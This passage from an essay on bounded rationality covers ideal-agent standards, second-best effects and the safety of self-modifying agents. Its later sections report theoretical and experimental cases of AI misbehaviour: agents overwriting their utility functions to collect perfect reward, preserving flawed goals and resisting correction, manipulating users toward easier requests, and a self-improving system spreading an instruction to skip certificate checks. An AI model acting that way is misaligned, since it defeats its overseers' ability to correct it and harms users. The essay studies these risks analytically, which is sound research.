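so the probability of each act is proportional to its default probability times $e^{\beta U(x)}$. When $\beta$ is zero the agent keeps to its defaults, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best act. If the sorting machine chooses left and right equally often by default, and the two directions have utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then a $\beta$ of 2.1 makes it pick the better direction 70% of the time, just as it does when it acts on one sample. A $\beta$ of 3.2 gives 78%, which matches a majority of three.

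This model is easy to work with because a single number summarises the agent's limits, but it doesn't count steps of computation. Suppose one of 1,024 identical buttons opens a door, and by default the agent presses one at random. Settling on the right button takes ten bits of information, whether a label marks it or the agent has to factor a 600-digit number to find it. The model also makes serious mistakes very rare, since the probability of an act falls exponentially as its utility falls, but a real agent may make a serious mistake because it hasn't worked out the act's utility.

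### The regress problem

If the sorting machine had to work out how many samples to draw, that would take time too, and so would choosing a method for working it out. Thorstad illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could first decide how to think about her savings, and before that she could decide how to choose a way of thinking, and so on without end. Each new decision problem seems to describe her situation more completely than the last, but she is less likely to have considered it.

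Some theorists have tried to define the rational choice as the limit of this infinite series. Thorstad doubts that this limit is very relevant to the problem people actually face. There may also be no acceptable solution. In one model by the economist Philippe Mongin, a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating gives the same answer whatever the world is like. Jon Elster suggested that at some level the agent should stop and act on what seems good enough. But the agent was already trying to decide whether and when to stop, and deciding what counts as good enough can take further thought.

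Thorstad judges each level separately. The hotel booking is rational if no other room has higher expected utility, and the decision to satisfice is rational if no other way of choosing a room has higher expected utility once the effort of choosing is included. The traveller can therefore deliberate rationally and still make an irrational booking. On Thorstad's view, Frank Knight confused these two judgements when he wrote in 1921 that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

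A well-known puzzle gives one reason to judge an answer separately from the policy that led to it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it actually costs 5 cents. They may have been right to rely on a quick method, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort. If so, Simon's view that behaviour is rational when it results from appropriate deliberation implies that "10 cents" is a rational answer. Thorstad can call the answer irrational and still approve of the policy.

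This stops the regress because an agent can meet a standard without first proving that it does. Thorstad adds that people probably face only the first few levels, since they can't deliberate about anything higher. The same issue arises for artificial systems. Horvitz noted that engineers have to limit the effort a program puts into choosing its methods, which they do with experiments or rules of thumb. In bounded optimality, the program never has to justify its own design, but whoever chooses the program still has to find a good one.

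### Finding the best program

That search can be intractable even when the best program is short and fast. Suppose a machine earns a reward only if it displays a setting of 400 switches that turns on a certain light, and the light's wiring encodes a 3SAT formula. The best program just prints 400 stored bits, which takes almost no time, but the designer has to solve the formula to write it. Psychologists who suppose that people have a well-adapted set of mental shortcuts face a similar difficulty. Otworowska, van Rooij and colleagues proved in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018) that fitting such a set to an environment is intractable in general.

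The agent doesn't have to do this search itself. Evolution may have done it for people, and a designer or training process can do it for machines in advance, on much larger computers and over a much longer time. The result can be used billions of times, which can justify the computation the search takes. It is reasonable to expect good programs from this, but not the best ones, because evolution and training are physical processes with their own limits. If P ≠ NP, neither can efficiently solve every formula encoded in the wiring. So a designer who aims for bounded optimality will usually get an approximation to it.

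That approximation is safe for some tasks. Given $n$ procedures, Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best sequence in about $n^2$ steps if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in a long interval. They also prove a guarantee for designers who have to learn the procedures from examples. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with its running time, and the designer's estimates of their quality are accurate to within 0.01, the sequence built from them will be at most 0.04 worse than the best possible. Small errors cause only a small loss here because each letter is a separate problem and the loss on any one is limited. The search can be much harder for deadlines in general. If the designer can only look up the chance that the deadline has passed by a given time, any method needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case.

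### Which limits count

Bounded optimality and resource rationality both depend on the machine and the environment. For example, if the sorting machine can move a parcel in less time than it takes to draw about six samples, it should guess without sampling. With hardware that draws samples faster, guessing may no longer be rational, because sampling could be worth the time.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr (2022) objects that there is no principled way to decide which limits excuse an agent. People usually accept slow thinking and a small memory as excuses, but not wishful thinking or unreliable shortcuts, even though these are also facts about how people's minds work. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that the limits that count are those of a mind's fixed architecture, the features that stay constant over time and across tasks. Nobody can be blamed for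 their short-term memory capacity, which is part of that architecture, but wishful thinking isn't excused because the same mind could have reasoned differently.

This line is reasonable for people, who can't change their architecture when they have to decide. It is less clearly reasonable for an AI system, because its designers can give it more memory, a larger network or more time. A mistake caused by the architecture might be excusable in the system, but not in the people who chose to run it on that hardware. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard that depends less on the exact machine. A program meets it if, on a machine faster than its rivals' by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any of them on all large enough problems.

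The choice of environments is harder to avoid. $V$ is an average, so a bounded-optimal program can neglect rare cases. Suppose a safety check lowers utility by 0.01 per decision and prevents a loss of 1,000 that would otherwise occur once in a million decisions. The check prevents an average loss of only 0.001 per decision, so the best program leaves it out. If the loss actually occurs once in ten thousand decisions, leaving out the check loses ten times as much utility as it gains, even though the program is still bounded-optimal for the environments its designer assumed.

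### Bounded inductive rationality

A learning agent can depend less on its designer's picture of the environment. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe one that faces an endless series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. Before each decision, the agent estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it satisfies two conditions:

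1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in those tests the hypothesis falls short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment and a bet that pays 1 if a certain distant binary digit of pi is 1, and 0 otherwise. An ideal agent would calculate the digit. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the promise is always accurate, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, so its estimates must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is enough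 to meet this promise. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise the agent's estimate for the bet to 0.5. Since the agent must earn what it estimates on average, it must nearly always take the payment when the payment is above 0.5 and the bet when the payment is below 0.5.

A program can meet both conditions by holding auctions. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, up to that budget. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the hypothesis receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but has an infinite total, so one that starts badly can always bid again. The program needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

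The theory also covers decisions in which no deterministic ideal agent can both have correct beliefs and choose the best option. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose. If it was going to choose the first, it would know that the second gives 1 and choose that instead, but then the second would give 0. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option nearly every time, because a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.5 for that option is always correct.

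Oesterheld and colleagues point out that their agents are much easier to construct than bounded-optimal ones, but behave well only in the long run. As with logical induction, nothing prevents bad choices for the first trillion decisions. The agents also consider only the reward from the present decision, even if it affects later ones. Two of them playing a game against each other can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. They may or may not learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

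The second condition would be dangerous in a world with irreversible mistakes. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a disastrous act, the agent has to keep trying that act forever, though less and less often. The theory assumes that another decision always follows a bad one, and that no single decision can reduce the reward by more than 1.

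## Whether an unreachable ideal can guide the design of real systems

The sorting machine of the last section can't match an ideal agent, which would send 70% of parcels the right way, but its designer can still learn from that figure. If the machine follows the majority of three samples and is right 61% of the time, better reasoning could add at most nine percentage points, because the remaining mistakes come from the evidence. If the designer treats 70% as the goal and keeps adding samples, though, the machine may become more accurate and still sort fewer parcels correctly per hour, because each parcel takes longer.

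### Three uses of the ideal

The designer in this example uses the ideal first to measure how well a system reasons, and then as a goal to build towards. Alignment researchers have also used it to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise expected-utility theory separately as a way to predict behaviour and as a design target. An objection to one use need not apply to the others.

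They cite an objection to the lens from the philosopher Adam Bales, who argued in 2023 that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have serious drawbacks and only limited benefits. Camara's theorem on intractable choice supports his argument. An advanced system might therefore never become a maximiser, however capable it is. They add that many existing systems are too approximate to analyse fully with the theory. They would rather base predictions on how developers train a system, commercial incentives or the computation available to it. Even if all this is right, no one could do better than 70% with the sorting machine's evidence.

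Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to perfect utility maximisation as a goal, even if a machine could achieve it. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points for an easy request and 6 for a hard one, and its designers build it to maximise its total over all the requests it will ever get. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for easier things, because a single utility function ranks every possible sequence of requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant no preference between different sequences, which would make its preferences incomplete, but they admit that nobody knows how to do this at scale.

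The uses of ideal rationality as a lens and as an endpoint are connected in one way. One reason for aiming at the ideal was the prediction that advanced machines would reach it anyway. If that prediction is wrong, anyone who still wants the ideal as an endpoint needs a different argument.

### Solving a problem with unlimited computation first

In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends first asking which program would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer. If nobody can write that program, nobody yet understands the problem, and a smaller computer won't help.

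His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside it. He was right about the Turk, but he also thought that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching through every legal continuation. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish it, and it took 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what a chess program had to work out.

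Nate Soares applies the method to alignment in *MIRI's Approach*. He supposes we have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. If a box printed a score for the amount of diamond, the computer could run a limited version of AIXI, with programs as its hypotheses about the box. This works if nothing can damage the box. Otherwise, the plan with the highest score is probably to open the box and make it print the highest possible number.

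Without a box, the computer would have to look inside each hypothesis and count the carbon atoms. But the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nothing in them marks which part represents a carbon atom. The goal also has to keep its meaning if the computer discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. More computation doesn't solve either problem. I doubt anyone would have isolated these problems so clearly while also worrying about running time, and isolating them seems to me the method's best result.

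Soares does not want anyone to run these algorithms. Deep Blue never searched the whole game of chess, and AI researchers use probability theory without trying to build a perfect Bayesian. Probability theory lets them notice, for example, that a system that gives a hypothesis a prior of zero can never learn that the hypothesis is true.

The method can also hide problems. Yudkowsky warns that some mistakes go unnoticed because nobody can run the code, and that assuming unlimited computation may remove the difficulty that someone wanted to study. An agent with unlimited computation never has to choose which calculation to do first or act on one that it hasn't finished, so a proof that it is safe doesn't cover mistakes that come from unfinished calculations. One commenter on *MIRI's Approach* argued that extra computing power might even make the problem harder, because an agent that can look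 very far ahead needs a utility function that makes sense in an enormous number of strange futures, while a more short-sighted agent does not.

Chess is also a favourable precedent, because its rules define exactly what a perfect player would do and a program that falls short only loses games. Richard Ngo has questioned whether intelligence is like this. He doubts "realism about rationality", his name for the view that there is a simple theory of ideal reasoning to discover. So far nobody has repeated Shannon's success for alignment. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky now believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. Their judgement concerns the difficulty of the whole problem and doesn't show that this particular method was a mistake.

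### Ranking imperfect agents

To be useful as a yardstick, an ideal has to rank agents that fall short of it, since every real agent does. Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, compares the norms of rationality to the rules of a library. Borrowers should return books on time, but those who don't should pay the fine. Similarly, a reasoner should conditionalise on all its evidence, but one that has forgotten some of it should conditionalise on what it remembers. On this view, ideal and everyday judgements of rationality use the same ranking and differ only in which limitations they take as given.

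This helps designers less than it might seem to, because Carr also holds that the ideal rules settle only the top of the ranking. For example, someone might jump straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is faultless by the ideal standard, because the theorem follows from the axioms. But most people would call it a lucky guess, and a community that can't check such leaps has good reason to discourage them. Carr concludes that the lower part of the ranking depends partly on convention, and that being closer to the ideal may not always be better.

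For credences, there is a more precise way to rank imperfect agents. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, measure how far an agent's credences $cr$ in the sentences $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are from coherence by

$$I(cr)=\min_{c\ \text{coherent}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|cr(A_i)-c(A_i)\big|$$

This is the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. It is also the most a bookmaker can be certain of winning from the agent if no bet has a stake above 1. For example, the agent with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation is 0.05 from coherence, which is why it lost $5 on tickets worth $100. If it lowers the 0.75 to 0.72, a bookmaker can be certain of winning only $2. An agent can therefore benefit from becoming more coherent even if it never becomes fully coherent.

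De Bona and Staffel use the same measure to extend conditionalisation, which is normally defined only for coherent agents, to incoherent ones. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in its negation. The first two should add up to the third but fall 0.1 short, so a bookmaker can be sure of winning 0.1. That sure win stays the same if the agent plans to have a credence between 4/9 and 5/9 in A when it learns B, but rises to 0.23 if the planned credence is 0.3. So an incoherent agent can update without becoming easier to exploit.

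Staffel also argued that an incoherent agent can always move towards coherence in a way that reduces its sure losses and makes its credences more accurate, whatever the truth is. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts this but shows that the agent's choices may still get worse. In his example, an agent knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. By squared distance, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If the agent adopts these, its total Brier score improves from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, and nobody can be sure of winning money from it any more.

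The agent now has to choose between two bets. The safer one pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the riskier one loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If it had gone by its original credence of 0.2 in heads, it would have taken the riskier bet, which is worth 4.6 on average. With its new credence of 0.5, it takes the safer bet, which is worth only 3.8. It should have kept its credence in heads at 0.2 and raised its credence in tails to 0.8. De Bona and Staffel's measure doesn't favor that repair over the one the agent made, because both pairs of credences are 0.6 away from where it started. To choose between them, the agent has to use what it knows about the coin. Staffel offers a way to evaluate credences, not general advice on how to repair them.

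The measure is also intractable to compute in general. Suppose an agent has only one credence, a 1 in some long logical formula. Its distance from coherence is 0 if the formula can be true and 1 if it can't, so an efficient way to compute the distance would also solve 3SAT efficiently. Designers can use the measure on small sets of sentences, or on test questions whose logical relations they already know, but a system can't in general find out how far all its credences are from coherence.

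### Correcting one error at a time

Konek's agent made a worse choice after it repaired its incoherence. An agent with two errors that cancel out can also make a worse choice after correcting one of them. Suppose an act brings a certain gain of 8 and a 10% risk of losing 100. Its expected value is 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2, so an ideal agent refrains. A real agent thinks the risk is only 5% but treats the loss as 200. It calculates 8 − 0.05 × 200 = −2 and also refrains.

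Its designers then notice that it overestimates the loss and correct the estimate to 100. It now calculates 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 3, so it acts, which has an expected loss of 2. The agent has one fewer error and is closer to the ideal, but it makes a worse decision.

Before the correction, the system would have decided rightly for any certain gain, because its two errors cancelled, giving the true expected loss of 10. After the correction, it estimates the expected loss at 5 and wrongly acts whenever the gain is between 5 and 10. If the designers had corrected its estimate of the risk instead, it would have estimated the expected loss at 20 and wrongly refused any gain between 10 and 20.

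The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result along these lines in 1956, known as the theory of the second best. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, explains when it applies. Suppose we want to maximise a goal $F$ that depends on at least three continuous quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$, subject to a constraint $G=0$. At the best point,

$$\frac{\partial F/\partial x_i}{\partial F/\partial x_n}=\frac{\partial G/\partial x_i}{\partial G/\partial x_n}\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n-1$$

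If something prevents one of these equations from holding, it is generally no longer best to satisfy the others, unless the best value of each quantity doesn't depend on the rest. It usually does depend on them if the quantities work only in combination, like a car and petrol, if one can replace another, or if they interfere with each other, like drinking and driving.

Daoust illustrates this with someone whose welfare depends on apples, bananas and cherries. The best affordable mix has equal amounts of bananas and cherries, and gives a welfare of 1.218. He then adds a restriction that distorts the balance between apples and cherries. The best remaining mix has about 1.5 times as many cherries as bananas, and gives a welfare of 1.108. Keeping bananas and cherries equal, as in the ideal mix, would give about 1.097.

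The difference here is only 1%, and the theorem doesn't establish how large it must be. The theorem therefore shows only that being closer to the ideal in one respect doesn't guarantee a better result, not that partial improvements usually do harm. The gamble is simpler than the cases the theorem covers, because the agent just chooses whether to act, but the problem has a similar cause. The right choice depends on the product of the risk and the loss, so whether correcting one helps depends on the error in the other. The example also supports using the ideal as a yardstick, because the designers could not have known that the original agent was deciding correctly without calculating the true expected loss.

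People who say that a system "approximates" an ideal agent often don't make clear what they mean. Daoust points out that it could mean having similar features, keeping the same relationships between them, or getting a result of similar value. His example is a perfect party with a hundred guests and enough cake for them. If nobody comes, a host who still bakes for a hundred copies one feature of the perfect party, while a host who bakes nothing keeps the amount of cake matched to the number of guests. An AI system might earn nearly as much reward as an ideal agent on average while reasoning quite differently. A safety proof that depends on how the ideal agent reasons would not apply to such a system.

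Copying an ideal agent's behaviour can remove useful safeguards. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, gives the example of dividing a restaurant bill. An ideal agent never makes a mistake, so checking the result would waste its time, but the rest of us should sometimes check. A fallible machine that imitated the ideal agent would skip the check and might also stop asking for a second opinion. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, shows that the same problem arises when agents form new credences, since the ideal rules don't always lead to the best outcome for a non-ideal agent.

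### The condition an endpoint must meet

Suppose a designer has proved that an ideal agent with a certain utility function would be safe. The real system will never be that agent. It goes through a series of versions $a_1, a_2,\dots$, until at some point the designers stop improving it and put it to use. Write $H(a)$ for the expected harm that version $a$ causes, and $h$ for the most harm that the designers are willing to accept. For the ideal to be a safe endpoint, they need

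$$H(a_k)\le h\quad\text{for every version } a_k \text{ that gets to act}$$

The safety property must hold for every approximation the system actually passes through as it approaches the ideal. A proof about the ideal agent covers only the limit of those approximations.

In the gamble, the order of corrections affects safety even though the first and last versions of the system are the same either way. If the designers correct the loss first and the risk second, the three versions cause an expected harm of 0, 2 and 0. If they correct the risk first, the expected harm is 0 throughout, because the middle version is too cautious to act. The designers can't always rely on caution, though, because in other cases refusing to act leads to disaster.

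Nor is it enough for the harm to shrink to zero as the system approaches the ideal. Take a choice that depends on one uncertain proposition. If the agent's credence in it is wrong by at most $\delta$, and the utilities at stake span a range $R$, then

$$\text{loss in expected utility}\le 2\delta R$$

This follows because the error changes the estimated value of each act by at most $\delta R$, and the agent compares two such estimates. The loss goes to zero as $\delta$ does, so this property is always robust in the mathematical sense. If the utilities span 10 units, as in the first umbrella example, an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.2. If getting wet is a catastrophe worth −1,000,000, the agent's credence has to be accurate to about one part in two million for the formula to guarantee a loss of less than 1. Reaching that accuracy would take about seven trillion runs according to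 the sampling formula for networks, even before the agent takes any evidence into account.

The designers therefore have to show how much harm an error of a given size can do, and that their system's errors are no larger than that size. They can make the first easier to show by limiting the loss from any one decision, which reduces $R$, and the second by using only networks of low treewidth. How much an error matters also depends on which safety property they want. A small error might barely affect an agent's willingness to accept shutdown, for example, but change which successor it decides to build.

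Where designers can't prove a limit on the harm a system could do, they can test each version before they let it act, but tests cover only what the testers thought to include. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One circuit it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested it in a simulation without radio waves, they would not have discovered how it worked.

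## Self-modification by agents that optimise imperfectly

In the last section, designers decided which version of a system would act next. A capable enough agent might decide this itself, either by rewriting its own program or by persuading its operators to change it or influencing how they build its successor. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would not change its goals, because a successor that wants something else is less likely to achieve what the agent wants now. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about perfect maximisers. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed that the theorem fails for agents that are only nearly perfect.

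### An agent that can rewrite itself

The agent in the model acts at each step and then receives an observation, as AIXI does. One part of each act affects the world, and the other sets the agent's policy for the next step. A policy is a rule for turning the history so far into an act. An agent that never modifies itself chooses its current policy again at every step. In a second version of the model, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, and then follows whatever policy is best by that function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a single policy can produce different acts after different experiences.

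The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later utilities by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose the agent expects to average 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, which is worth 60 in total. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

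A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. Using the command would give it a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 100, so it uses the command and stops caring about chess. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and people may find the agent hard to stop.

An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions no matter what it installs. It expects 60 whether or not it uses the command, so it is indifferent and may use it by accident. Designers who think of an agent as separate from its environment typically build this kind. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the original AIXI makes a similar assumption, that nothing in the environment can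 overwrite its policy.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function $u_t$, but it predicts that the policy it installs, $\pi_{t+1}$, will choose the next act. The value of an act $a_t$ after a history $h$ is then

$$Q_t(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later and $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value, judged by $u_t$, of letting $\pi_{t+1}$ take over. This agent can see that a successor with the new utility function would have no reason to win. If the successor would average only 0.1 per step by the present standard, the command is worth about 10, so the agent keeps playing chess.

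Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal loses nothing from being able to rewrite itself. Suppose it considers a successor that would act worse than its present policy after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, installing this successor has strictly lower expected utility than keeping the present policy, so a perfect maximiser won't do it. Any successor it does install must act as well as the original in every situation that can arise. The same reasoning applies to every later choice of successor. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

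Under the theorem, the agent preserves whatever it started with, including its designers' mistakes. If its initial utility function is wrong, the agent will resist correction. Its designers might have made it explore at random so that it wouldn't stay in the room forever, as AIXI did with a dogmatic prior. The agent may remove this exploration because exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the software that reports its wins.

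### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues keep this model but drop the assumption of perfection. Their first agent has the right utility function, beliefs and discount factor, but makes suboptimal choices. The value of its choice is within $\epsilon$ of the best available:

$$Q(h,\pi(h))\ \ge\ \sup_a Q(h,a)-\epsilon$$

The other three agents maximise perfectly but with wrong information. One has a utility function that is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ for any history. Another has beliefs wrong by at most $\epsilon$ about the probability of any set of next observations. The last discounts by $\gamma$ when the correct factor is some larger number $\gamma^*$. For each agent, the bound limits how far the value it gets from step $t$ onwards can fall below the best it could still get.

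| Imperfection | Largest possible loss from step $t$ onwards | Example with $\epsilon=0.001$, where 100 is attainable |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | $\min\left(\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ | 0.001 at step 1, 100 from step 1,147 |
| Wrong utility | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))$ | 18 at every step |
| Wrong discounting | about $(2\gamma^{*k}-1)/(1-\gamma^*)$ | 87 at every step, if $\gamma=0.9$ and $\gamma^*=0.99$ |

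The first three examples use a discount factor of 0.99. In the last row, $k$ is the number of steps the agent's own discounting takes to halve the weight of a reward, about 6.6 for a factor of 0.9.

### How a tolerated error grows

The bound for suboptimal choice has a short proof. Let $\delta$ be the expected loss from step $t$ onwards. At step 1, the agent discounts this loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. Its choice at step 1 is within $\epsilon$ of the best, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\epsilon$, and therefore $\delta\le\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other part of the bound holds because no agent can lose more than the total attainable value. A perfect maximiser has $\epsilon=0$, so its loss is 0 at every step, which is essentially the earlier theorem.

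Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent can lose about as much as the bound allows. An example is a numbered series of programs, each of which runs for one step and then hands over to the next. Programs 1 to 1,146 take an act that earns 1, and all later ones take an act that earns 0. From step 1,147 onwards the agent earns nothing, which is a loss of 100 when valued at that step. Discounted to step 1, the loss is 0.99<sup>1146</sup> × 100, or about 0.000995. This is within the tolerance of 0.001, so program 1 still qualifies as a nearly perfect chooser.

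Program 1 would qualify at any later step too. If someone restored it at step 1,147, the agent would earn full reward for another 1,146 steps. But program 1 replaces itself with program 2, whose discounted loss is about 0.001005, slightly outside the tolerance. Each later program is a little worse, and none of them has to meet the standard program 1 met.

The possible loss grows tenfold every 229 steps, reaching 1 at about step 688 and 10 at about step 918. Making the agent more accurate doesn't help much. If its error were a million times smaller, it could still lose everything attainable after about 2,522 steps. The discount factor matters much more. With a factor of 0.9, at most 10 is attainable, and the agent can lose all of it after about 89 steps. With a factor of 0.999, it can lose everything attainable after about 13,810 steps.

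The bound is an average over what the agent might observe, so a serious failure can come much earlier if it is rare. For example, at step 1, an agent with an error of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99 could install a successor that behaves perfectly unless its first observation is a particular one-in-100,000 event, in which case it earns nothing from then on. The expected loss is less than 0.001, so the agent may consider this successor acceptable.

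### Why wrong information doesn't compound

A perfect maximiser with wrong information installs only successors that are as good as itself according to that information, so they keep its mistakes but don't add larger ones. As with the single choice in the last section, an agent whose estimate of every policy's value is wrong by at most $d$ can lose at most $2d$.

Suppose one act earns 1 and another earns 0.998, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.999 to both. The agent is indifferent and may take the worse act every time. It then loses 0.002 per step, which adds up to the 0.2 in the table.

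If an agent discounts future rewards incorrectly, the loss can be large from the start. For example, an agent might use a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.99. It would then prefer a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards to nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever afterwards, because it values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. With the correct factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.

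For wrong beliefs, the bound means that the agent itself gets no worse, but the harm it does can still accumulate. In an example equivalent to one that Tětek and colleagues use, the agent chooses at each step between a safe act and one with a 0.2% chance of ending all reward forever. It believes that both acts have a 0.1% chance of doing so, so it may choose the risky one every time. If it does, its expected total is about 83 instead of 100, and by step 1,147 there is a 90% chance that the disaster has happened. After the disaster, no policy could earn anything, so by the measure in the table the agent is no longer losing any value.

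This example also shows that patience can only help so much. A discount factor of 0.999 delays the worst effects of suboptimal choice, but the agent with wrong beliefs would then lose two-thirds of the attainable value, up from 17% at 0.99. For an agent with all four imperfections, Tětek and colleagues add the four bounds together. The total can grow over time if the agent's choices are suboptimal at all, and an agent that can't compute the best act will usually make some suboptimal choices.

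### What the worst case assumes

The chain of 1,147 programs works like a time bomb, and an agent with a small error has no particular reason to install one. Tětek and colleagues say their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. But the results do show that proving the first version chooses almost perfectly places no useful limit on what its distant successors do. Such a proof therefore can't meet the last section's condition that every version that acts must be safe.

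Discounting is essential to the result. If the agent's designers discounted the future as much as the agent does, a loss after a thousand steps would hardly matter to them. The problem arises when they care about the long term but make the agent discount for some other reason, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computation. For an agent that adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting, the same proof would bound the expected loss from any step onwards by $\epsilon$. But staying within 0.001 of the best total over a million steps is a much harder standard.

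The model also lets the agent change itself in any way at any time. Real agents have less control, though Tětek and colleagues suggest that one in a complex environment might achieve almost any change given enough time. In the model, no human can correct the agent. The agent is also separate from its environment, and rewriting itself has no side effects there. For an agent that is part of its environment, self-modification may not even be definable, because there is no clear line between changing itself and changing its surroundings.

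One fix would be to require every successor to be within $\epsilon$ of the best when it takes over. The loss from any step onwards would then never exceed $\epsilon$. This requirement is hard to check reliably. An agent that checks its own successors may make the same kind of error in checking them as in choosing them.

### Later work

No later work appears to extend this theorem to agents that have limited self-modification, that humans can correct, or that are part of their environment. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) cites both papers as conditional results. It describes as an open question whether goals and constraints persist when systems based on language models revise their own methods of improvement many times. More recent papers study related problems under different assumptions.

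In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider agents that change how they learn from data. Suppose an agent uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this fits the data better. With ten points, a polynomial of degree nine can fit any labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the polynomial will classify new points correctly. They prove that the standard guarantees of learning still hold after self-modification exactly when the models the agent can reach have limited capacity, meaning roughly that they can't fit arbitrary labels on arbitrarily many points. They suggest accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity within a limit. In this model, the harm comes from having too little data and can occur without discounting.

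Pu and colleagues describe Roesner and Kohno's experiment with a system that rewrites both a coding agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. This looks more like wrong information passed from one version to the next than an error that grows exponentially.

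A blog post from Redwood Research proposes that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if each one must pass fixed but unreliable alignment tests. The post presents this as a hypothesis that may not always hold. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes detecting such drift by comparing each new version with the original instead of the version just before it, so that many small changes can add up to a visible difference.

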